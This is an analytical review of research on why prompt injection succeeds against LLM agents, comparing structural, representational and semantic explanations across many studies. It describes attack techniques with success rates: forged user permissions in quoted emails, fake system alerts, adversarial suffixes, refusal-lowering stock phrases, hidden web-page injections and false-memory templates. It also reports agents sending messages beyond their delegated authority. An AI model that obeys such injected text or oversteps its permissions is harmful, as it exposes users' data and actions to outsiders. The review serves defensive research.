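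In the tool-choice experiment by Yu and colleagues, transferring the value along their role direction usually switched the model's choice, while transferring everything except that value switched it in just 4% to 7% of cases. A small difference along this single direction could therefore decide the outcome even when overall similarity stayed high.

The evidence that this happens in real attacks is weaker. Yu and colleagues tested their role direction on 240 AgentDojo attacks set in a chat workspace. Editing the hidden state along this direction left the attack success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B close to the original 34.6%. Editing along a direction computed from the difference between successful and resisted attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the role edit lowered the rate only from 32.5% to 31.6%, while the second edit lowered it to 19.5%. So some narrow part of the hidden state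 affects these attacks, but it isn't simply the direction that separates instructions from data in controlled prompts.

The replacement experiment in *IterInject* may have failed for several reasons. An earlier draft of an attack may be a poor source of a "resisting" state, and the paper does not report that the earlier draft failed in every pair. Wen and colleagues found that their method depended heavily on the source of the replacement and on the setting. It reversed only about 12% of compliant answers on two collections of more varied prompts, and replacing the state at one token did not control agents that worked through several steps.

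An agent can also return to the injected text after its hidden state is edited. Yu and colleagues edited the last position before the next action in 96 runs where attacks originally succeeded 84.4% of the time. The edit reduced success to 31.3% at layer 20, but only to 54.2% at layer 24. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 reduced it to 32.3%. At that depth, the model apparently still drew on the email's own hidden states, which the last-position edit left unchanged.

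The similarity result doesn't refute role confusion for a more basic reason, which is that Ye and colleagues' claim concerns the hidden states of the injected words, whereas Chen and colleagues compared states at the end of the prompt. Attention scores depend on both sets of states. If an injected line comes to resemble user text internally, its score may rise, and the exponential turns a small rise in score into a large gain in weight. A misread role could therefore take effect by shifting attention.

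### Learned gates

If injected text acts through attention, a developer might block its influence there. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, built a defence on this idea. Software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. The trusted label covers the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own writing, while tool output is untrusted. Each head then learns a gate $G$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of labels, and the weight that token $n$ gives to token $j$ becomes

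$$\tilde\alpha_{nj} = \frac{G_{c_n c_j}\, e^{s_{nj}}}{\sum_k G_{c_n c_k}\, e^{s_{nk}}}$$

where $c_n$ and $c_j$ are the labels of the two tokens. In the opening example, a gate of 0.1 on the inbox reduces the weight of the stranger's request from 0.42 to 0.09 and raises that of the user's request to 0.88. It also reduces the rest of the inbox to 0.03, which would make a summary difficult if every head did the same.

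Training adjusts only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 in Llama 3.3 70B. It rewards answers that follow the user's instruction and ignore a command in the untrusted text.

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with adaptive attacks, in which another model learns by trial and error to write injections that work. With the gates added, the best attacker's success rate fell from 97% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b and from 99% to 1% on Llama. Against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model itself to ignore injections, the best attackers reached 85% and 82%. The low figures for the gates may partly reflect poorly trained attackers, since an attacker trained against a gated model rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. A different attack, with access to the model's internals, still succeeded 50% of the time against gated gpt-oss-20b, using about three times as much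 computation.

Gates can be expected to stop injections, since the attention equation in the impossibility proof implies that an email given no weight has no influence. It is more informative to measure how well the gated model can still use what it reads, and here the results were mixed. On AgentDojo, the gated Llama completed 52.4% of user tasks under attack, compared with 36.2% for the ordinary model, while attack success fell from 23.1% to 0.9%. But on AgentDyn, a benchmark of agents in changing environments, it completed only 18.3% of tasks without any attack, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary model.

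Shilov and colleagues tested whether the differences between heads matter by comparing the learned gates with a version that reduced attention to untrusted text equally in all heads of gpt-oss-20b. With a moderate uniform reduction, the model completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. With the learned gates, it completed 59.6% of tasks and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. A stronger uniform reduction lowered attack success to 1.5% but also lowered task completion to 50.8%. The heads through which injected commands take effect must therefore differ at least partly from those the model needs for using an email's contents.

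Some heads learned to attend more to untrusted text. Without gates, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11.0% of the injections in a set of emails. It flagged 28.2% with only the gates on these heads active, and 3.1% with all the gates active. An assistant with all the gates active would thus be unlikely to send the stranger the spreadsheet, but it would also rarely warn the user that the stranger had asked for it.

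The success of the gates supports the structural explanation for the attacks tested. Each gate uses only labels supplied by software, not the content of a request, so the model became more robust without learning to judge requests better. This evidence is not conclusive, because the gates would also protect a model that correctly identified a request as coming from a stranger but would otherwise have followed it.

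Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes. With the gates, the probes identified tool output more accurately and gave injected text lower user scores. This fits the idea that attacks fail when the model represents roles correctly, but the gates also changed attention. Because they treat tool output differently from user text in every layer, they probably leave a trace of the true label in the hidden states. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the improved representation protected the model or was a by-product of the change in attention.

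### Why a head favours the injected text

None of these experiments explains why the injected text gets a high attention score. An attention head may respond to text that resembles a user's request, as the representational explanation would suggest. It may respond to any command, regardless of who wrote it. Or it may respond to whatever seems relevant to the task, including a false statement that the model has no evidence against. All three would produce a similar shift of attention from the user's request to the injected text.

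To separate the effect of the text's role from these other influences, an experimenter could take an injected line that draws strong attention, reduce only the component of its hidden states that marks it as user text, and recalculate the attention scores. If the scores fell sharply and the attack stopped, that would be evidence that the misread role had attracted the attention. If the scores stayed high, the heads must be responding to something else about the line. Shilov and colleagues had role probes and measurements of individual heads, but they ran the reverse test, changing the gates and observing the effect on roles.

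In some attacks, heavy attention to the attacker's text is appropriate. An assistant handling the travel refund has to read the claim of approval, and that sentence produces the same attention weights whether or not the approval is real.

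## What changes when wording varies and meaning stays fixed

Rewording an injection while keeping its meaning helps decide between the explanations, because only the representational one predicts that an injection will succeed more often the more it sounds like a trusted role. Ye and colleagues found that wording had a large effect when they removed the reasoning style from their forgeries, but forged reasoning is a special kind of attack.

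### Ordinary paraphrases

*GitInject* (2026) tested paraphrases of two injections on an agent that works on code repositories, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. One injection tried to manipulate the agent's approval of a code change, and the other tried to extract a secret access token. Another model wrote ten paraphrases of each, keeping the goal but varying the phrasing, the order of sections and the harmless text around the command. The researchers tested each paraphrase separately in the agent's configuration file and in the description of a proposed code change. All 20 succeeded in the configuration file, and all 20 failed in the description.

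Each paraphrase ran only once. If the true success rate in the configuration file is $p$, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $p^{20}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.86. The test could therefore have missed a small effect of wording, but not one as large as Ye and colleagues found.

The representational explanation is consistent with this result, because the paraphrases may all have sounded equally like instructions. It has more trouble explaining the effect of location, because a model that obeyed whatever sounded like a user should have followed at least some of the commands in the description. A developer does want the agent to follow its configuration file, so the model may have been right to rank the file above the description. The mistake would then be letting an outsider edit the file.

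*Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks on a decision system called Jev, varied the wording more systematically. The researchers marked the injected instruction as important, added a phrase telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, did both, or rewrote the instruction in a conversational tone. They kept the rest of the input the same. In most cases the attack's effect hardly changed. Where it changed more, it usually weakened, especially when the researchers added the phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. Training on familiar attacks may have made the model less likely to follow instructions containing that phrase. The phrase also adds meaning, because it makes explicit that the new instruction conflicts with the old ones.

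### Answering by sentence pattern

Wording can also affect a model through grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that occur often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?" have the same template, but only the first makes sense. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the sentence's pattern instead of its meaning.

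The researchers trained three open OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the words or used the pattern of a different kind of fact. The table shows how often the largest model gave the correct answer.

| Wording | Usual pattern for this kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
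|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to accuracy, while changing the pattern cut it by more than half. But the pattern wasn't enough by itself, since the models in this experiment were usually wrong when the words were random. This differs from the paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

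The training data also encouraged the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences stating only that two things were associated, so the subject and the pattern were the only clues to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on form, as the representational explanation requires, but not how often ordinary training has this effect.

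The evidence from models that other developers trained is weaker still. When classifying the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. But a model will score lower on close copies of prompts it has failed, whatever the reason for the failure. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on the data in question.

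They also tested whether sentence patterns could bypass refusals. To 1,000 harmful requests, they added a stock phrase from a set of reasoning exercises in which the model had never seen a refusal. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused as follows:

| Phrase placed before the request | Same sentence pattern as the stock phrase? | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0% |
| Exact stock phrase | Yes | 2.5% |
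| Synonyms | Yes | 35.7% |
| Antonyms | Yes | 19.5% |
| Random words | Yes | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | No | 34.9% |

Shaib and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the pattern, but the table doesn't support that well. The synonyms have the same pattern and nearly the same meaning as the stock phrase, yet they reduced refusals no more than the paraphrase did. The exact words seem to matter most, perhaps because an answer so often followed them in the model's training data. This is still an effect of form, since neither the pattern nor the meaning explains it. The result is evidence about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, because the whole prompt came from the user.

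### Strings with no meaning

Adversarial suffixes, the meaningless strings that can make a model answer a harmful request, are a more extreme case. The best-known method for finding them, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to repeatedly replace tokens with others that make a chosen response more likely. The suffix contains no reason to comply and leaves the request as harmful as before, so persuasion in the ordinary sense can't explain why a model answers only when the suffix is present.

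*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of jailbreak suffixes to the last few tokens before the answer. At those tokens, the suffix contributes far more than usual to the attention calculation, and the request contributes less. This shift is stronger for suffixes that work with many different requests. When the researchers suppressed it, fewer jailbreaks succeeded and the model remained about as useful.

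Such strings don't work on every model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective against both models it examined, and used suffixes from another source instead. When suffixes work, they are good evidence that form alone can defeat a model's judgement, though again only in jailbreaks.

### Requests in the form of data

In earlier tests at Zenity Labs, models complied with malicious requests written as structured data, such as lists of named fields, but refused the same requests in ordinary language. The researcher first thought this happened because a rigid format left the model with so few likely next tokens that the attacker controlled the output.

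He withdrew that explanation in Zenity Labs' *The Geometry of Safety Failures in Large Language Models*. Using an OpenAI interface that shows the probabilities of likely next tokens, he found that the model was about equally confident after structured and plain prompts. The likely tokens often differed between the two, but the structured format hadn't narrowed the model's choice.

He then compared activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, of which hidden states are one kind. The activations for structured and plain prompts pointed in different directions. In three open-source safety classifiers, the activations for malicious structured prompts that got through were close to those for harmless prompts. He shifted the activations towards the plain-text direction by adding increasing multiples of the average difference between structured and plain prompts. The classifiers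 gradually began to block the structured prompts again, although the text had not changed.

This resembles role confusion, in that formatting moves a text to a part of the representation where the model treats it differently. However, the plain prompts were malicious ones that the classifiers had blocked, so the difference between the two groups may include whatever makes a classifier block a prompt. Adding that difference might make the classifier block harmless structured prompts too. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to steer harmless prompts the same way and check that they still passed, but the post doesn't report this control.

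The experiment also tested only classifiers, which label a prompt as safe or unsafe, not assistants that choose between a user's request and a stranger's. Zenity Labs, a vendor's research group, gives no success rates.

### The format of a web page

An agent that reads a web page may receive it as plain text, HTML or another format. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested whether the format affects injection. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections that people had already placed online. They then took 100 different injections, gave 13 models each affected page in four formats, and asked for a summary.

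The last column below corrects for runs in which the model produced no usable answer. It does not appear in the paper.

| Format of the page | Injection followed | No usable answer | Injection followed, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

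Most of the errors occurred because the HTML and raw responses were too long for some models. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it is incomplete because the small models that followed injections most often also handled long inputs worst. Errors were rare in plain text and snapshots, so the fairest comparison is between those two. Models followed about 51 of 1,300 injections in plain text and about 14 of 1,300 in snapshots.

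Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the clues that plain text removes. Most of the injections they found were invisible to human visitors. HTML shows that a line is in a comment or has a font size near zero, but in plain text the same line looks like an ordinary sentence. However, a snapshot may also omit some hidden text, leaving the model with no injection to follow.

If their explanation is right, models use evidence about where text appears on a page when they receive it. That supports the structural explanation, because the software discards information about the text's source before the model processes it. It also fits the semantic explanation, because a command that someone has hidden from human readers deserves more suspicion than the same command in plain view.

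### Nonsense against coherent text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of form and meaning in prompt injection. It tests two attack methods on agents in 80 AgentDojo cases covering office work, banking, travel and team chat. One method used GCG to find 15 nonsense tokens to put before the attacker's request and 15 to put after it. The other, TAP, had GPT-5 write coherent text, observe the agent's response and revise the text.

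Each method had a version for one known task and a version meant to work across many tasks. The multi-task versions give a cleaner comparison because both put new text around a request without changing its wording.

| Text around the request | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, for one task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| Nonsense, across tasks | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| Coherent text, for one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
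| Coherent text, across tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that an attack's semantic structure matters more than its exact tokens. But on Qwen3-4B, attacks with meaningless text succeeded in nearly a quarter of attempts, more often than the plain request or the same request surrounded by random characters. So an injection can succeed against this model without a convincing argument.

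The size of the gap also depends on how well each method searches. In two of the four domains, replacing GCG's calculated choices with random ones gave a success rate of about 33%, compared with 25% for the calculated choices. Since random choices did at least as well, GCG had probably not found the most effective nonsense. On office tasks, the across-task nonsense already did at least as well as the coherent text.

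The comparison in the GPT-5 column is even less fair. GCG needs access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so the researchers reused strings they had found on smaller open models, whereas they revised the coherent text against GPT-5 itself. In a separate test, nonsense strings found on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models, succeeding in 22% to 36% of attempts, but succeeded in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that such strings exploit peculiarities of one model family, but it doesn't rule out similar peculiarities in GPT-5.

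Coherent text can also succeed because of its form. Many of the successful attacks on Qwen3-4B imitated a system alert, claimed administrator authority or inserted a line that appeared to end the email. These attacks were coherent but also written to sound like a trusted role, so the representational explanation predicts their success too.

These imitations mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded fitted the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the injected text looked like ordinary payment instructions with the attacker's account number. GPT-5 output a warning that the number didn't look standard and a request for confirmation, but still used the false details. In another, the injected text presented deleting a file as a required step before creating the calendar event the user wanted. Neither attack had to pose as the user or the system.

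Hofer and colleagues write that the vulnerability is "not merely structural but semantic", but they use "semantic" broadly. In their account, models lack the ability to decide when to comply based on both an instruction's provenance and its intent. Failure to track provenance is a structural fault, so their conclusion favours neither explanation.

### Commands in pictures

Meaning can also reach a model without any words. In *Securing Agentic AI*, NVIDIA's security testers showed models puzzles made of rows of pictures. A printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat followed by a document became a command to read a file, because the Unix command for this is "cat".

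A row of pictures has none of the phrasing of a user's request, so typical user style can't be necessary for a model to act on a command. NVIDIA points out that filters looking for suspicious text, including text inside images, would miss commands given as pictures. But its post reports no success rates and describes no competing task from a user. Without such a task, it may be reasonable for a model to treat a picture puzzle as a request to solve it. The demonstrations would be evidence about prompt injection only if the pictures had arrived in a web page or email while the user had asked for something else.

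### The few constructions that recur

Attackers mostly reuse a small number of constructions, although they could in principle use any string. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the web, though they searched for known phrases and so would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording. For *SoK*, a survey of the field, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them using PIAtlas. This classification has six classes, divided into 34 techniques, and is based on what the attacker changes while the request itself stays the same.

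Of the labelled attacks, 4,663 came from fixed test sets and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people revised their attacks against a defended email assistant. The table gives the share of attacks in each class, and one attack can belong to several classes.

| What the attacker changes | Fixed test sets | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
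| The apparent source, for example with a fake role tag | 35% | 76% |
| How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| The situation, such as a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

In the fixed test sets, 77% of attacks used one or two classes. Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three classes.

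The second row of the table corresponds most closely to the representational explanation and the fourth to the semantic one. Competitors facing a live defence used both techniques far more often than the writers of the test sets did. But the table counts all attempts, whether or not they worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition succeeded.

These combinations make it hard to tell why an attack succeeded. A common template in AgentDojo puts its text inside a tag that looks like an official notice and also claims, in prose, to come from the user. If the model obeys, either part may be responsible, and an experimenter would have to remove one part at a time to find out. The PIAtlas appendix expresses one request through each of the six classes, which is suitable material for such a test, but Damianakis and Psounis don't compare how often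 models follow each version.

### Whether stronger models now fail on meaning

The GPT-5 results suggest that as models improve, they stop obeying text that merely sounds authoritative and fail mainly when a malicious request fits the task. Other evidence supports the first half. Almost all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web directly try to override the model's task. In plain text, small models followed 8.0% of them, while the larger and closed models followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Closed models also pointed out the injection in 25.1% of all runs, compared with 4.8% for small models.

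*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that capability and robustness were only weakly related in a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent act harmfully and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the more capable models. But 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model failed on every closed model, so the closed models seem to no longer have some of the weaknesses that remain in smaller developers' models.

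The idea that only failures of meaning remain has less support. Removing the reasoning style weakened Ye and colleagues' forgeries on GPT-5 models too, so form still had a large effect on models that ignore an ordinary fake system alert. These models may have learned to resist the forms that developers knew about while remaining vulnerable to forms that nobody had tried.

Some reusable attacks also still work on newer models. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text hidden in documents could make assistants save false memories about their users. One template succeeded more than 97% of the time on GPT-5.4 and more than 99% on GPT-5.5 across many different false memories and documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to affect later actions. The template worked without a separate argument for each false memory, so its success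 can't depend much on how well a particular memory fits the document. But saving facts about the user is a normal part of an assistant's job, so it may be easier to make a model do that than to make it send a file.

Competitors and automated attackers also keep whatever works. If developers train a model to reject fake alerts, successful attacks will contain fewer of them, whether the model has learned to track sources or only to recognise alerts. To find out which, an experimenter could rewrite the false bill that GPT-5 accepted in several styles, keeping the account number and apparent sender the same. Hofer and colleagues didn't try this. If every version succeeded equally often, style could hardly be the cause. The model would be accepting the payment details because bills normally contain them, and it would need some way to check whether these were true.

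## When the model misjudges whether a request is legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a prompt injection succeeds when the model wrongly concludes that a request is appropriate in its setting. They think injection is increasingly a problem that careful reading can't solve, just as reading a bill carefully won't show whether its account number is right. In May 2026 they rejected the usual description of injection as instructions hidden in data, because so much of the data an assistant handles consists of instructions. Colleagues ask for replies, suppliers ask for confirmations, and a saved procedure tells an agent how to do a job step by step. An assistant that ignored all such instructions would be useless. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a study of injection detectors, similarly distinguishes instructions in data that conflict with the user's from those that agree with them.

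### Contextual integrity

Their account builds on contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. A clinic may send a patient's test results to a specialist under the norms of medicine, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these parameters from sharing information to any action an assistant might take. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the stranger's email.

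| Parameter | Question about the action | The stranger's request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | An unknown outsider |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The same outsider |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employees whose salaries the file lists |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | Confidential pay records, sent by email |
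| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | None, since the user asked only for a summary |

For an assistant, the transmission principle depends mostly on what the user has delegated. The subject row adds the employees, whom a ranking of sources leaves out. They have an interest in the outcome even though they are neither the user nor the stranger.

An attacker can supply a false value for any of these parameters. A forged sender line changes the apparent sender, and a claim that the finance director has cleared the file changes the apparent transmission principle. The attacker can also leave all five unchanged and argue that the assistant should act anyway, perhaps because someone will suffer if it waits. Nissenbaum's theory allows such arguments because a flow that breaks an established norm is only presumed wrong. A fair judgement then weighs the interests of the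 people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian fit older attacks into the same scheme. They class a command to ignore earlier instructions as a false claim of authorisation, but this is strained because the command contains no claim about who authorised anything. One can describe almost any attack as a false value for some parameter, so the scheme's fit is weak evidence that models fail in this way.

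### Emails that differ by one clause

To test the idea, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ by one clause. In one version, the clause claims authority that the user hasn't given, for example by saying that company policy has already cleared the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the neutral version, the clause says an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the stock phrases of prompt injection.

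Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were close to guessing when tested on which of the 8,400 emails claimed authority, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. These detectors learned to recognise the vocabulary of older attacks, so the result doesn't show that the task is hard. A detector trained on the pairs would probably do much better, since claims of prior approval have typical phrases. But it would also flag true claims, because the email doesn't show whether approval was actually given.

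Next, Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign-70B acted as the email assistant. SecAlign-70B is a version of the same Llama model, trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers to ignore injected commands. The user asked only for something like a summary in half of the runs and also authorised replies in the other half. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Read-only request, neutral email | Read-only request, email claiming authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, email claiming authority |
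|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

According to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, neither model should have sent an email after a read-only request. Llama sent one about half the time, and SecAlign did so in 85% to 88% of cases. The false claim of authority added only 4 percentage points for Llama and 3 for SecAlign, so the models mostly overstepped without anyone lying to them.

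The models may have overstepped less often than the table suggests. The prompt that generated the emails assumed an assistant told to do only what the user had explicitly asked. But the system prompt in the experiment told the assistant to send mail when appropriate, to judge this partly by common norms of communication, and to act without checking with the user first. Confirming receipt of a contract is a common courtesy, so some of these replies may have been reasonable under those instructions.

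The gap between the two models is harder to dismiss, because both had the same instructions. When the same models read 4,300 injections people had written for LLMail-Inject, neither sent an email. SecAlign's resistance to recognisable injections evidently didn't help it judge what the user had allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training targeted the typical form of an injection, or assumed a simpler setting in which no outside text should prompt an action.

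The experiment doesn't show whether the models misjudged the request or mistook its source. A model could internally represent a line saying that a reply would be fine as permission from the user. Llama's weights are public, so role probes like those of Ye and colleagues could test this, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian looked only at behaviour.

### Forged permission

In a harder test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The attacking model was given the assistant's system prompt and revised each email after feedback from a judge, but it wasn't allowed to give the assistant direct commands. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised sending. The original emails from the paired dataset had succeeded in 0.67%.

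The attacker had up to 45 attempts at each scenario, which accounts for part of the gap. If every email had an independent 0.67% chance of success, at least one of 45 would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0067)^{45} \approx 0.26$$

So repetition alone would have reached about 26%. The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, which also suggests that the content of the emails accounted for most of the success. The best emails also worked on other models without revision, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

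The most common strategy was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. In one case the paper traces in detail, a user named Michelle asked for a summary of messages about training. In an email, the attacker claimed that a colleague had cleared her assistant to send a confirmation. Claude reported the claim to Michelle and declined to act on it. When the permission appeared in a forged message from Michelle, Claude accepted it as hers and offered to send the confirmation. It became more cautious when a later forgery gave only vague permission, which it judged too weak for a formal audit record. It sent the confirmation once the forged permission covered that kind of reply.

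Claude considered the scope of the permission much as a careful human assistant would, but it was wrong about who had written the permission. The 96.7% is therefore ambiguous evidence for the semantic explanation. Ye and colleagues' account predicts that a model will mistake text in the user's voice for the user's own, even inside tool output. But Claude described the forgery as an email that Michelle had sent on a particular date, so it seems to have correctly placed the text in the inbox and believed that she wrote it. Users' genuine replies often appear in quoted threads under the same tool tag as forged ones, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as a search of Michelle's sent mail.

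Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told an attacker not to invent permissions and to rely on argument alone, for instance that a delay would harm the user. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. The researchers treat the figure as a qualitative result because the attacker often broke its rules and made up a permission. In one success that followed the rules, a conference organiser wanted confirmation that the user would moderate a panel. GPT-5.2 held back through seven emails but replied to the eighth, in which the organiser supplied the wording and said that an assistant should simply handle this sort of thing.

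Nobody posed as the user in that exchange, so it fits the semantic explanation better than the forged messages do. But the last email was also the one most like a user's request, since it told the assistant plainly what to send and to whom. Outsiders can't probe GPT-5.2's hidden states to see whether that resemblance affected the outcome.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Two more experiments involve no deception. In the first, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets a colleague request certain kinds of work from the assistant, and the colleague then asks for something else. For example, Noah allows Lena to have project tasks created and updated, and she asks the assistant to raise a task's priority. The assistant should check with Noah. The table shows how often each model did what the colleague asked without checking.

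| Model | No earlier requests from the colleague | After 1 to 10 permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The earlier requests seem to have helped the models work out what a loosely worded permission covered. The history hadn't just made them reluctant to act, since all three models carried out permitted requests more than 91% of the time with or without it. The prompt that generated the scenarios describes the opposite effect, in which an agent that has complied repeatedly begins to exceed its permission.

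These models had the colleague's name and were still wrong about what she could ask for. This looks like a failure of judgement, but the role tags may also have contributed. In the paper's sample conversations, the colleague's messages appear in the user's turn and are tagged as the user's, with only a line of ordinary text identifying her as the sender.

The other experiment gives the clearest evidence that models misjudge legitimacy. In each of 100 scenarios, an internal colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks for an internal action that the user has delegated, such as updating a tracker, and a message to the outside contact, which the user has not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the models extended permission for one request to the other because both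 arrived in the same thread.

When the user added that outside communication needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude. A model that mistook the colleague's request for the user's could have treated the request itself as the sign-off, but GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. Apparently, they distinguished the colleague from the user but misjudged how much the colleague could ask for until the user stated the limit.

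### Requests that look like the next step

If a model judges a request by how well it fits the situation, injected requests should succeed more often when they resemble a step in the user's task. Several studies have found this pattern. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) planted false steps in the plan that Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, follows. When the user wanted an opinion, steps written to fit the task succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for steps with no link to it. For factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. Fit helped in both cases, though the kind of task made a much larger difference. These rates are a poor guide to injections in a stranger's email, which is less trusted than an agent's own plan, but location doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of steps because both were planted in the plan.

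*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares individual cases in which an attacker wanted the same action from an agent. When the attacker used the injected text to declare the user's task over and demand the action, the agent recognised an attempt to override its instructions and went back to work. When the attacker presented the action as part of the work already under way, the agent carried it out and then finished the user's task. The paper offers these cases as illustrations and does not estimate how often this happens.

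Some agents reason that an injection is an ordinary part of the page. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reproduces reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 concluded that an injected button was there to reveal the rest of an email, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 concluded that a fake policy notice was blocking its view of some reviews. Written reasoning doesn't always show what caused an action, but in both cases the model misread what the text was for.

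Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, proposes that such results depend on the injection's "semantic distance" from the task. He tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on 20 tasks. Injections placed in the output of the first tool the agent used succeeded in 12 of them. In five tasks the injection failed wherever he placed it, and he noticed afterwards that these injections asked for something remote from the task. In one, the user wanted to send the team a thank-you note, and the injection asked the agent to secretly send a copy to an outsider. By contrast, an agent asked to find and summarise a financial report did follow an injection to forward it to a supposed regulator.

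The evidence for distance as the cause is thin. Rashidi didn't vary distance independently, and several of the five injections also asked for deletions or covert copying, which safety training may discourage whatever the task. In two of the five, the agent answered without using any tool in the main run with the injection in the first tool's output, so it never saw the injected text and could not have resisted it.

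The user's wording also matters. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) tested computer-use agents and found that attacks succeeded more often against every agent when the user gave general instructions instead of detailed ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns users against broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence the agent. A broad request leaves the agent to work out what the user would want, so many more actions look like a natural next step.

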